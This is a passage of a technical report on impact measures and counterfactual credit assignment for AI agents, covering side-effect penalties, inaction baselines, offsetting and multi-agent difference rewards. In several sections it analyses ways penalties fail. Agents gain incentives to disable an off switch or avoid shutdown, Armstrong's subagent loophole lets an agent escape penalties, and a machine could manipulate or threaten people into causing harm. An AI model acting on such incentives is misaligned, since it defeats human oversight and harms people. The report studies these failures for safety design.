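COMA also subtracts a counterfactual term at every step, but this doesn't encourage agents to climb onto the ledge. When the difference is the reward, the 9 points a robot earns on the ledge add to the value of climbing onto it. COMA's policy gradient uses the difference only to adjust the probability of the action the agent has just taken, in a state it has already reached. The value of climbing comes from Q, an estimate of the group's actual future reward.

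Suppose the robot is standing below the ledge with ten steps to go, and climbs half the time. The group's future reward is −10 if it climbs and 0 if it stays. COMA subtracts the average, −5, so climbing gets a signal of −5 and staying gets +5. If the algorithm subtracted −100 instead, the signals would be 90 and 100. Each climb would then make climbing more likely, but each decision to stay would increase the chance of staying by more, and the average update would be the same as before. It would take many more samples to detect that staying is better.

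The choice of subtracted term can still affect how well agents learn. Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with a version that subtracted the expected future reward from the current state, averaged over every agent's actions instead of just one agent's. COMA had a higher average win rate on all four StarCraft maps, by 4 to 10 percentage points, although the error margins overlapped on three of them. Neither subtraction changes the average direction of the update, so the gap probably comes from noise and from errors in the learned critics.

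Dr.Reinforce, which sums aristocrat utilities over the rest of the episode, is a less clear case. Castellini and colleagues present a proof that the whole subtracted sum leaves the average update unchanged. The proof moves that sum outside the average over the agent's current action, which is valid for the current step's term but not for the later ones, because the current action affects later states.

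Dr.Reinforce is therefore short-sighted, by this report's own derivation. At each later step, the aristocrat utility averages zero over the agent's own policy in every state, so later steps contribute nothing to the average update and the agent learns only from an action's effect on the immediate reward. If climbing doesn't lower the immediate reward, the robot has no reason on average to prefer the floor.

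For the same reason, the earlier point that errors in Dr.ReinforceR's reward network add only noise holds only for errors about the current step. Errors about later steps can bias the update. The rover experiments may not have revealed either problem, because a rover that moves closer to a landmark immediately raises the team's reward.

### Why designers give up signed scores

Impact measures rarely use signed scores, even if such scores leave the agent's preferences intact. One reason is that a signed score requires a measure of harm, h, and a designer who has one hardly needs an impact measure. Since the default cancels in a single step, the designer could put h directly into the reward and skip the counterfactual.

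Impact measures are meant for designers who don't know h. Attainable utility preservation, for example, measures what the agent is able to do, and an increase in that ability isn't necessarily good for people. Turner and colleagues consider an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 and being off is worth 0. If shutdown is the baseline, an agent that disables its off switch would get a credit of 250 under a signed rule, no penalty under a truncated rule and a penalty of 250 under an absolute rule.

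Overman and Bayati give a related reason for the absolute version, which is that it helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

But a rule that penalizes every change penalizes good changes as well as bad ones. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and gets a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. If two reactions make the same amount of product, but one releases 10 kg of toxic waste and the other releases 30 kg of oxygen, the AI chooses the toxic one. No weight on the penalty can fix this, because a lower weight still favors the smaller mass and a high enough weight makes the AI shut the plant down. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

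Attainable utility lets a designer choose auxiliary rewards that reflect which effects are good and bad. But Lindner and colleagues point out that this brings back the original problem of specifying what people value. Impact measures can therefore reduce the need for a measure of harm, but in cases like the plant they can't remove it.

### When benefits pay for harms

Even designers who know what is good and bad may not want signed scores, because a large enough benefit can cancel a harm. Richens and colleagues give the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under both treatments, 80% survive.

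The default action in the table is to give no treatment. The harm figures come from Richens and colleagues, and the other figures follow from their setup if a treatment's effect is independent of whether the patient would have recovered without it.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive only because of treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die only because of treatment | 0% | 10% |
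| Signed penalty | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Truncated penalty | 0 | 0.1 |
| Absolute penalty | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The signed penalty is harm minus benefit, the truncated penalty is harm alone, and the absolute penalty is harm plus benefit. The two treatments are equal only under the signed penalty. Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. Treatment 1 also ranks above treatment 2 under the absolute penalty, but giving no treatment ranks above both, since every life saved adds to the penalty.

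With a signed penalty, a gain on one goal can also offset a loss on another. Krakovna and colleagues' general formula applies the scoring rule to each source of value, then sums the results. Suppose an action raises one value by 5 and lowers another by 3. The signed penalty is −2 because the gain outweighs the loss, while the truncated penalty is 3 and the absolute penalty is 8.

Richens and colleagues propose to keep the ordinary measure of well-being U and subtract an extra charge for harm:

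V = U − λh,

where h is now the truncated difference from the default and λ sets how averse the agent is to causing harm. Benefits count once and harms count 1 + λ times. This also repairs the tie in the shelf example. If U is minus the number of broken vases, and the default is to do nothing, the three actions score 0, −4 and −6 − 2λ. The robot now has a reason to steady the shelf, but only because U already says that broken vases are bad.

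In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximizes her average return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. A signed score leads to the same choice with any fixed default.

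If the default is to leave the investment alone, multiplying by 20 has an average benefit of about $2,058 and an average harm of about $158, by this report's calculation. The assistant switches to the safe trade once it counts a dollar of harm about 13 times as heavily as a dollar of benefit.

Using a statistical model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%. The default was a dose of zero.

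They also prove that harm aversion requires a counterfactual. If an objective depends only on actions and outcomes, then under mild conditions some change in the environment will make it favor a needlessly harmful action, meaning one that does more harm than an alternative at least as good on average. Their objective V avoids this in every environment and for every default. But this guarantee doesn't help a designer choose a default, because harm is already defined relative to the default.

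### When every action changes everything

Giving up signed scores has another drawback in chaotic environments, where tiny disturbances grow into large differences. Lindner and colleagues argue that the state after almost any action there will differ greatly from the state after inaction. The agent then has a strong incentive to do nothing.

A simple model, worked out for this report, shows why the scoring rule matters. Suppose that the harm after moving and the harm after doing nothing are independent and normally distributed, with the same average and the same standard deviation σ. The signed difference then averages 0, but the truncated difference averages 0.56σ and the absolute difference averages 1.13σ. Doing nothing always scores exactly 0 because it reproduces the baseline. Both unsigned rules therefore penalize moving, even though it is no more harmful on average than doing nothing.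 Using the same random draws in both worlds worked well in the wildfire simulator, but it wouldn't keep the outcomes matched here, because the action itself is enough to make them diverge.

Lowering the weight of the penalty would let the agent move again, but Lindner and colleagues warn that it could also let the agent cause real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. They think the problem is most serious when the environment is sensitive to typical actions that an agent needs for many tasks, such as moving. If only unusual actions have large effects, such as firing a weapon, penalizing them does little to hinder normal work.

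An agent that is better at predicting consequences has a stronger incentive to do nothing, because it can foresee more of the differences its actions will make. Limiting its predictions would be a poor solution, since it needs them to avoid side effects.

A designer could describe the world in less detail, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggested. For example, an AI that forecasts online sales could work with total demand instead of modelling each customer. But chaotic effects can appear in coarse descriptions too, and an advanced AI might change how it represents the world.

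Lindner and colleagues favor comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, instead of two particular histories, and averaging over disturbances that the agent didn't cause. In the simple model above, the two distributions are identical, so moving would get no penalty. An action that made a hurricane much more likely would still get a penalty. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact measure that implemented this approach. The approach would probably help less with an agent that could measure the disturbances precisely, because there would be little uncertainty left to average over.

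## Delayed effects and the incentive to undo them

Comparing outcomes only one step after an action misses harm that arrives later, as when the robot moved the vase onto the belt. Inaction rollouts, which simulate futures where the agent does nothing more, catch such harm. But once the agent has been penalized for a predicted harm, it may have no reason to prevent it.

### Inaction rollouts

After each action, the designer runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the stepwise baseline. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the first rollout ends with a broken vase and the second with an intact one, so the robot receives the penalty for the drop itself.

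The designer must also choose which moments of the two futures to compare. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this is simple to compute but misses everything that happens afterwards. They use a weighted average over all later times instead:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γV(I(s)) + γ²V(I(I(s))) + …].

Here V(s) is the value of state s according to one source, such as an auxiliary reward, I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In a deterministic world, the same average follows from a recursive formula:

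RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s)).

The recursion in the paper has an extra factor of 1 − γ on the last term, so it doesn't match the sum. The penalty applies the scoring rule to the baseline's average minus the actual state's average.

Suppose V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks, γ is 0.9, and the vase breaks three steps after the state we are judging. The actual state's average is then 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27 and the baseline's is 1, so the penalty is 0.73. A single comparison two steps ahead would give a penalty of 0, and one five steps ahead would give 1. The average includes effects at every delay but gives little weight to long delays, so the penalty would be only 0.04 if the vase took 30 steps to break. A single comparison can also come too late to detect a temporary effect. If the robot blocks a doorway for two steps, a comparison five steps ahead gives a penalty of 0.

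Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after the action being evaluated. If a robot jumps and then does nothing in the simulation, it can't plan its landing, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that the robot would have avoided. They suggest having the simulated agent follow its current policy after the action instead.

### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that rollouts still miss some delayed effects. In its example, a robot has to go from a house to a store, so it opens the door and steps outside. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Closing the door takes one more step and saves the vase.

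To work out the penalties, we count a harm of 1 if the vase ends up broken. When the robot opens the door, the rollout from the actual state ends with a broken vase and the rollout from the baseline ends with a whole one, so the penalty for opening the door is 1.

At the next step, the door is already open in the baseline, so the vase breaks there. If the robot walks away, the vase breaks in both futures and the penalty is 0. If it closes the door, the harm is 0 in the actual future and 1 in the baseline, a gap of −1.

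| Scoring rule | Open the door | Then walk away | Then close the door | Total, door left open | Total, door closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truncated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the signed rule rewards the robot for closing the door. Under the truncated rule, the robot has already been penalized for endangering the vase and gets no reward for saving it, so it takes the faster route and leaves the door open. Under the absolute rule, the robot gets the same penalty for saving the vase as it got for endangering it.

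The inaction baseline handles this case correctly under all three rules. If the robot had stayed at home and done nothing, the vase would be whole, so the robot receives a penalty if the vase is broken and none if it is whole. This is why the 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode.

### What the signed penalties add up to

The signed total in the table equals the final harm minus the harm if the robot had never acted. The following derivation, made for this report, shows that this is true more generally.

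Suppose the world is deterministic, the episode ends at time T, and only the harm at the end counts. Let H(s) be that final harm if the agent does nothing from state s until the end. The signed stepwise penalty for the agent's action at time t is

H(sₜ₊₁) − H(I(sₜ)).

Doing nothing for one step and then doing nothing until the end is the same as doing nothing from sₜ until the end. Therefore H(I(sₜ)) = H(sₜ), and the penalty is H(sₜ₊₁) − H(sₜ). Over the episode, every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

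H(s_T) − H(s₀).

The first term is the actual harm, and the second is the harm under inaction from the start. With signed scores and full rollouts, the stepwise baseline therefore gives the same total as the inaction baseline.

The other two rules use the same forecast H but add up its changes differently. The truncated rule penalizes only rises in the forecast, while the absolute rule penalizes both rises and falls. If a robot opens and closes the door ten times before it leaves, its total penalty is 0 under the signed rule, 10 under the truncated rule and 20 under the absolute rule.

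The result also solves the ledge problem, in which a robot collected difference rewards by standing where doing nothing would make it fall. If the difference reward includes a rollout to the end of the episode, the robot loses points for the predicted fall as soon as it climbs up. Its total for ten steps on the ledge is then −10, the same as when the counterfactual branches off at the start. Here H has to count everything that happens during the episode, not just the end, but the terms cancel in the same way.

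Several assumptions matter:

- All rollouts have to end at the same moment. If each one looks five steps ahead, the forecast reaches one step further every time, and harm that first appears in the new step breaks the cancellation.
- The model has to predict the effects of doing nothing correctly.
- Discounting leaves a remainder. With a discount factor of 0.9, closing the door one step after opening it earns back only 0.9 of the 1 point, though this is still better than leaving it open.
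- Randomness is less of an obstacle if H is the average harm under inaction. The terms still cancel, but the total then compares what actually happened, including good and bad luck, with an average outcome.

The closest published result is in Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of impact measures. They describe an earlier proposal that charges the agent at each step for the change in its distance d from the baseline:

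γ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ; s′ₜ).

The discounted total depends only on the final state and equals γᵀ · d(s_T; s′_T). The extra γ in the first term makes the intermediate distances cancel despite discounting. The distance can be unsigned, because the agent gets credit whenever it shrinks. But with an inaction baseline, the agent also gets credit for undoing something good.

### Useful and harmful offsetting

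Closing the door is a form of offsetting, since the robot undoes an effect of its own earlier action. Putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt is also offsetting, and the agent in the Vase world did this under several penalties with the inaction baseline. A designer wants the robot to close the door but doesn't want the agent to put the vase back. The inaction baseline can reward both actions, while the stepwise baseline with an unsigned rule rewards neither.

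*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* distinguishes the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task. The open door is only a means of getting to the store, and the task doesn't require it to stay open, whereas saving the vase is the point of the rescue. The paper proposes keeping the inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the effects that belong to the task. Designers can't be expected to list everything the agent should not do, but specifying the task's intended effects is part of saying what the agent should do.

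We can apply this to the earlier Vase example, in which the robot lost 3 points for every step the vase was safe and 18 steps remained after the rescue. With a single reward of 50 for the rescue, the robot scored higher by putting the vase back. Suppose it instead receives 5 points for every step the vase is safe. Leaving the vase alone then gives it 18 × (5 − 3) = 36 points, while putting the vase back after two steps gives it only 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. Any reward above 3 points a step removes the incentive to put the vase back.

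Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, the states in which the task is complete can contain side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them. In the example, if the robot could save the vase sooner by jamming the belt, it would earn 5 more points for each step it gained, which could outweigh the penalty for some damage to the belt. Second, many tasks have no distinct completed state. A robot that sorts parcels all day, for example, collects its reward bit by bit. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. With the single reward of 50, the robot had nothing more to earn after the rescue, but with continuing rewards it could lose up to 36 points if it were switched off.

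The third objection is a particular problem for this proposal. With the inaction baseline, agents already disabled their off switch when the penalty covered only losses, and rewards for staying on would strengthen their incentive to do so.

Lindner and colleagues suggest separating the two kinds of offsetting with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. For a task with a goal state, the baseline would stop the agent from undoing the goal state's effects and let it undo everything else. Taking the vase off the belt causes the vase to survive, so the robot must not undo that effect. Arriving at the store doesn't cause the door to be open, so the robot may close it. This approach requires a causal graph of the environment, and Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem.

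If task rewards are rare, a designer could also restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns one. The robot earns its reward when it rescues the vase, so the new baseline contains a safe vase and the robot gains nothing by putting it back. When the robot goes to the store, it earns nothing until it arrives, so the baseline still contains the closed door on the way there. The new baseline would include any harm already on its way at the restart, so the designer would need a rollout at that point.

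Naiff and Goel instead distinguish cases of offsetting by when they happen. They think offsetting soon after an action is often useful and seldom very harmful, but undoing old changes can do severe harm because other people may have made decisions based on them. They consider having the agent plan a limited number of steps ahead and comparing the plan with inaction over the same period. The agent could then close the door behind it but would have no reason to undo last year's work. The comparison would still miss harm that arrives after the period ends.

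### Preserving future tasks

The 2020 paper also replaces the usual deviation measure with one based on the assumption that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. The method therefore adds a hypothetical second task after the current one, in which the agent must reach a state chosen at random from all possible states. The faster the agent could do this, the larger the auxiliary reward it earns.

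On its own, this reward causes interference. In the sushi restaurant, the agent takes the dish off the belt because some possible future tasks involve the dish. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that starts from the inaction baseline. Both agents head for the same goal, and the reward arrives only when both have reached it. In a deterministic world, the reward for one future task is

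γ^max(n, n′),

where n is the number of steps the real agent needs and n′ the number the reference agent needs.

With γ = 0.9 and a reference agent that needs five steps to reach a goal, the agent gets 0.59 whether it needs three steps or five, and 0.43 if it needs eight. It gains nothing by making a goal easier to reach than it would have been under inaction. If the reference agent can't reach the goal, the reward is 0 whatever the agent does. The diner eats the sushi in the reference world, so the agent has no reason to save the dish.

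The paper also defines interference formally. An auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if, without the task reward, some policy earns more from the starting state than the baseline policy does. This definition is based on the idea that an agent should depart from the default only for the sake of its task. In deterministic environments, the new reward never creates this incentive. Since max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, no policy can earn more than γ^n′ for a future task, and the baseline policy earns exactly that.

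However, the definition doesn't detect harmful offsetting. An agent with no task reward has no reason to rescue the vase, so it is never in a position to put it back. In a deterministic world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline and a penalty for losses only. With discounting, that combination made the agent return the vase to the belt in the earlier experiments. The future-tasks method should therefore make the agent return the vase too, unless the designer changes the task reward.

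Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on gridworlds. In their Vase test, the vase stands in the agent's path instead of on a belt. In the two coin tests, the agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes into places from which it can't move them. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
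|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural network with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward failed in the coin tests because a collected coin disappears, so the agent loses the reward as soon as it does its task. The reward then no longer protects the boxes. The exact future-tasks method with a baseline avoided every problem it was tested on, but it ran out of memory on the largest map. The neural network could handle that map but still caused about one side effect per episode.

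The weight of the auxiliary reward was the highest at which the agent could still do its task. Choosing the weight this way doesn't require a hidden score of the designer's true preferences, as it did in the earlier experiments. The agents also learned the effects of doing nothing from their own experience, and the results were similar to those from a perfect model. But none of these maps contains a delayed harm like the open door, so the case for running the baseline from the start still depends on the worked example.

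### Paying to limit one's own choices

An agent is time-inconsistent if it would accept a loss now to restrict what it can do later. Some impact penalties make agents time-inconsistent, as in the door example.

Suppose the designer follows Lindner and colleagues' suggestion and uses the robot's own policy in the rollout after each action, while the baseline rollout still does nothing and the scoring rule is truncated. The penalty for opening the door is 0 if the robot is going to close it, because the vase stays whole in the rollout, and 1 if the robot is going to leave it open. Once the door is open, closing it and leaving it open both have a penalty of 0, and leaving it open is faster. While it is still in the house, the robot would therefore give up some reward to bind itself to closing the door, because it would otherwise have a reason to change its plan. This restriction is harmless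 because it leads to the behaviour the designer wants.

In the post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the low-impact proposal, describes a more worrying form. The penalty in attainable utility preservation depends on what the agent could do, so an agent can lower it by limiting its own future actions. For example, an auxiliary reward might give 1 for reaching a red button, multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. An agent five steps away could get 0.59, and one four steps away could get 0.66. A step towards the button therefore incurs a penalty of 0.07, even if the agent is only passing by. If the agent could first make itself unable to turn while walking, it could pass the button without becoming any more able to press it. It would follow the same path with a smaller penalty, and would lose only an option it never meant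 to use.

### Subagents

Armstrong's main example of such a restriction is an agent that builds a second machine, a subagent, to do its work. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) notes that the stepwise penalty is always 0 when the agent does nothing, because the actual state and the baseline are the same. An agent that builds a subagent and then does nothing forever therefore incurs no penalty for whatever the subagent does.

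Building the subagent need not incur a large penalty either. In Armstrong's gridworld, the agent assembles a robot without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction, and attaches the legs last. Throughout the construction, the agent can reach the red button as quickly as before, so a one-step comparison shows no change in the agent's abilities and the penalty is 0.

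Victoria Krakovna replied in the comments that this is another delayed effect. Inaction rollouts compare a future with the subagent to one without it, so the agent is penalized for the subagent's later actions when it builds the subagent. The agent could escape the penalty only if the subagent never earned any of the auxiliary rewards, and the designer can make this difficult by choosing suitable rewards, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the state before the subagent existed.

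Armstrong answered that a penalty for building the subagent deters the agent only if it is larger than the penalty for the agent's other ways of doing the task. The agent is penalized only once, and a capable subagent could control its effects on the auxiliary rewards very precisely, so building it might carry a smaller penalty than almost any other useful action. In a later post, Armstrong accepts that with inaction rollouts the agent can't build the subagent entirely without penalty. The agent really does nothing after building the subagent, so the subagent can't behave well in the simulated future and badly in the real one.

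The seriousness of the loophole depends on what the penalty measures. If it measures the state of the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of quantities does, then with an inaction baseline the penalty is the same whichever machine caused a change. This is also true of the harm forecast H in the derivation above, provided the model can predict what the subagent will do. But if the penalty measures the agent's own abilities, a subagent can gain abilities that don't count as the agent's, which weakens a rule against becoming able to press the red button into a rule against actually pressing it.

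This loophole has limits. The agent has to give up control of the subagent, because a subagent that obeys orders adds to the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel note that a subagent lets the agent avoid penalties for gaining abilities but not for losing them. For example, an agent that gives its only legs to the subagent can no longer reach the button, and is penalized for that loss.

### Delayed credit in the wildfire benchmark

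A one-step difference reward misses delayed benefits in the same way. In the wildfire simulator, the reward that Moghaddasi computes by replay counts only the burning that an agent prevents within one step. Ground crews can wet a burning cell, which puts it out within the same step, or clear a firebreak, which often helps only when the fire reaches it. If the fire is still some way off, clearing the firebreak prevents no burning in that step, so the reward is 0. In later steps, the firebreak is present in both the actual world and the replay, so the crew never gets credit for the burning that the firebreak stops.

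The learning algorithm adds the rewards of later steps to each action's return, so a crew's walk towards the fire gets credit for the suppression that follows, even though the walk itself earns no reward. This doesn't help with the firebreak, because none of the later rewards includes the burning that the firebreak prevented. A good firebreak could even lower the crew's later rewards, since a smaller fire leaves less burning to prevent.

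The difference reward still worked better than the alternatives. On one fire that Moghaddasi had chosen in advance, crews trained with it mostly wetted cells at the fire's edge, and the fire went out after 69 steps with a burn score of 4.0%. Crews trained on the shared reward or on a critic's credit let the same fire burn until the 100-step limit, with a score of about 18%. Wetting is the kind of tactic a one-step reward should favour, and ground crews in this simulator could use it freely because they never ran out of water.

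Moghaddasi therefore retrained the teams under different rules. When each crew had to refill after eight uses of water, the difference reward's lead over the shared reward fell from 7.3 to 5.2 percentage points. Moghaddasi then kept this limit and also let firebreaks start from burned ground, not only from the map's edge or another firebreak. With both changes, the lead was 9.9 points, with burn scores of 11.3% against 21.2%. The difference reward beat the shared reward in all eight pairs of matched runs under each set of rules. It can evidently be useful without counting delayed benefits, but these tests don't show how much better a reward that counted them would do.

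The simulator could compute such a reward by replaying more than one step, which Moghaddasi leaves to future work. Moghaddasi already uses replays to the end of the episode to check the credit that the critics assign. In these replays, the teammates' actions stay fixed for the first step, and then every agent follows its trained policy and reacts to what it sees. This is close to the rollouts that Lindner and colleagues recommend.

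These longer replays are much noisier. With 16 replays for each of an agent's 20 possible actions (320 simulated endings per decision), the measured credit was about as large as its error. Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action for one critic, and even that was too few to rank the actions reliably.

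## Counterfactuals when several agents share the environment

In the wildfire benchmark, the one-step replays held the other crews' actions fixed, while the longer replays let those crews react to the change. Papers on difference rewards and impact measures often choose between these approaches without discussing the choice. Classic difference rewards keep the other agents' recorded actions, while inaction baselines simulated from the start let the other agents respond, so the two methods can score the same action very differently.

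### The corridor and the lamp

Suppose a robot parks in a corridor and blocks a person who wants to pass, a harm of 1. The person detours through a dark room and breaks a lamp, a harm of 5. The total harm is 6.

A difference reward removes the robot from the corridor but keeps the person's recorded moves. In this counterfactual, the person still walks through the dark room, even though the corridor is clear, and breaks the lamp. The counterfactual harm is 5, so the robot's charge is 6 − 5 = 1. If we simulate the person's behaviour instead, the person finds the corridor clear and never goes near the lamp. The counterfactual harm is then 0, and the charge is 6.

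If parking there saves the robot time worth 2 points, the robot parks under the method that gives a penalty of 1, because it still gains 1 point. Under the method that gives a penalty of 6, it would lose 4 points, so it stays out.

The smaller penalty is still factored, because that property is defined with everyone else's actions held fixed. The loss from parking would be only 1 if the person were going through the dark room anyway, but the person goes there because of the robot.

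### How much of an effect passes through other agents

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from the full effect of an action, including everyone's reactions, and work out how much of it passes through the agents' later actions. To apply their method to the corridor, we also need the total harm when the robot is parked and the person walks down the corridor as if it were clear. Suppose the person bumps into the robot, for a total harm of 3.

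| | Person detours | Person walks down the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Robot parked | 6 | 3 |
| Corridor clear | 5 | 0 |

If we split the full effect of 6 by changing one thing at a time, 2 is left unexplained. Moving only the robot lowers the harm by 1, from 6 to 5, and changing only the person's route lowers it by 3, from 6 to 3, for a total of 4.

Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid the gap by making the changes in sequence. They first change the agents' later actions, which lowers the harm from 6 to 3, and then change the state, which lowers it from 3 to 0, so the two parts add up to 6. Changing the state first would lower the harm by 1, and changing the actions would then lower it by 5. The part that passed through the person is therefore 3 or 5, depending on the order.

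Their main example is a simulator of sepsis treatment in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one case where the treatment failed, they estimate an 82% chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 45.6% of the override's effect would have come from what the clinician and the AI did afterwards, and 54.4% from the change in the patient's condition.

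The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the first part between the clinician and the AI. It adds the agents one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. A method introduced in *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) measures these changes by letting chosen agents react while the rest repeat what they actually did. The clinician's and the AI's separate effects can't simply be added together, because across 8,728 alternative actions in simulated failures, their sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%.

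Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the split to assign blame. A clinician should be able to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to the change. If we leave out the AI's responses, the clinician bears 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. By the same reasoning, the fair penalty for the robot over the lamp depends on whether it could have known about the detour.

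Two causal models can fit the same data equally well but give different estimates of what would have happened, so Triantafyllou and colleagues have to add an assumption about how chance enters the model.

### Clinginess

The penalty of 6 gives the robot a reason to stay out of the corridor, but also a reason to control the person. If the robot parks and locks the door to the dark room, the person can't reach the lamp, and the penalty falls to 1 as long as the measure of harm ignores the locked door.

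In 2018, Turner, later the first author of *Conservative Agency*, called agents "clingy" if they prevent other people's effects as well as their own, as the robot does when it takes sushi off the belt. The inaction baseline solves that case but doesn't protect people's reactions to the agent, since those happen only if the agent acts. In an example from the online discussion of Turner's proposal, an AI finds a cure for cancer and keeps it secret because people would use it and so change the world.

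Turner studied how to identify the effects for which a machine is responsible, using a game between the machine and a human, who can represent everyone else. Both players move every turn, see each other's earlier moves and can always do nothing. The machine perfectly predicts the human and the consequences of every move.

If the machine acts only once, Turner penalizes it for anything that would not have happened if it had done nothing. If it acts repeatedly, the human can watch it and change plans, and this comparison would penalize the machine for the human's change of plans. Turner therefore uses a counterfactual in which the machine does nothing but the human acts as if the machine had carried out its plan. The classic difference reward uses the same counterfactual.

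That version fails when the human's options depend on the machine. Suppose the machine pushes a vase to where the human can reach it, and the human decides to break it. Without the push, the human couldn't have broken the vase, so it stays intact in the counterfactual and the machine is penalized for the human's decision.

At each turn, Turner therefore compares the future in which the machine stops after its current action with the future in which it stops just before that action. The human responds to the push a turn later, when both futures already contain the push, so the response cancels out. Turner also counts only effects that occur. Otherwise, a machine that pushed a vase off a table and caught it would be penalized for a breakage that never happened.

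An impact measure that penalises the machine for people's reactions gives it a reason to stop people from acting, a problem known as clinginess. Ignoring those reactions solves clinginess, but it works only if nobody can manipulate people. Otherwise the machine can avoid penalties by getting the human to do the damage, for example with threats. Turner suspected that this trade-off was fundamental. Distinguishing a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it by choice seemed to require a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

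A commenter agreed that the incentive to manipulate people could be very bad but questioned the other half of the trade-off, arguing that stopping people from acting is itself a large effect, so penalizing the machine for people's reactions might simply teach it to avoid undue influence. Turner replied that it was unclear how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the machine a strong incentive for offsetting. The commenter also raised the problem of delayed effects, and Turner clarified that both simulated futures continue after the turn in question.

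The two sides later discussed the stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts. Once the agent has acted, people's reactions are part of the baseline, so the agent has no further reason to prevent them. Turner still worried that the agent would restrict people in advance. The corridor example shows both points. The penalties below were derived for this report using the truncated rule, again assuming that the locked door is harmless.

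| Order of actions | First charge | Second charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, then lock the door | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Lock the door, then park | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the robot parks first, it gains nothing by then locking the door, because it has already been penalized for the lamp and the truncated rule gives no credit for saving it. If it locks the door first, it gets no penalty for that, because the corridor is still open and the person doesn't need the other route. When it then parks, the person can't reach the lamp in either future, so the penalty is only 1.

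Methods for dividing up an effect can also overlook the influence an agent has through other agents. In a gridworld test by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a language model gave instructions to two robots. The researchers made one robot pick up a different object, and the language model changed its instructions in response. The language model's share of the effect was still zero, because its instructions could affect the outcome only through the robots' later actions, which the method sets directly. An agent that manipulates people only by talking to them would get no share for the same reason.

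Another approach is to measure what other people can still achieve instead of what they change. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) adds a term to the agent's reward for how well others are likely to do once the agent has finished. In one of the paper's kitchen tests, an agent that ignored others left the fridge open and spoiled the remaining ingredients, so the next cook couldn't make a salad. Under this measure, locking a person out of a room counts against the robot if the person has something to do there.

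The designer has to guess what the others want and supply a probability distribution over their possible goals. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also let the agent give some of those goals negative weight. In their example, an agent that doesn't want a deer to eat the vegetable garden might build a fence. This is sensible for deer, but negative weights bring back a reason for the agent to restrict others. Because the others act only after the agent has finished, the method doesn't cover people who react while the agent is working.

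### Credit when teammates respond

A team that works in a fixed order has the same problem as the robot and the person. The ordinary aristocrat utility holds everyone else's actions fixed, while the sequential version by Deshmukh and colleagues fixes only the earlier ones. With R for the team's reward and a₁ to aₖ for the actions of the first k agents, agent k's learning signal is

Aₖ = E[R | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁].

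The first term is the expected reward after agent k has acted, and the second is the expected reward just before it acts. Both expectations include the responses of later agents.

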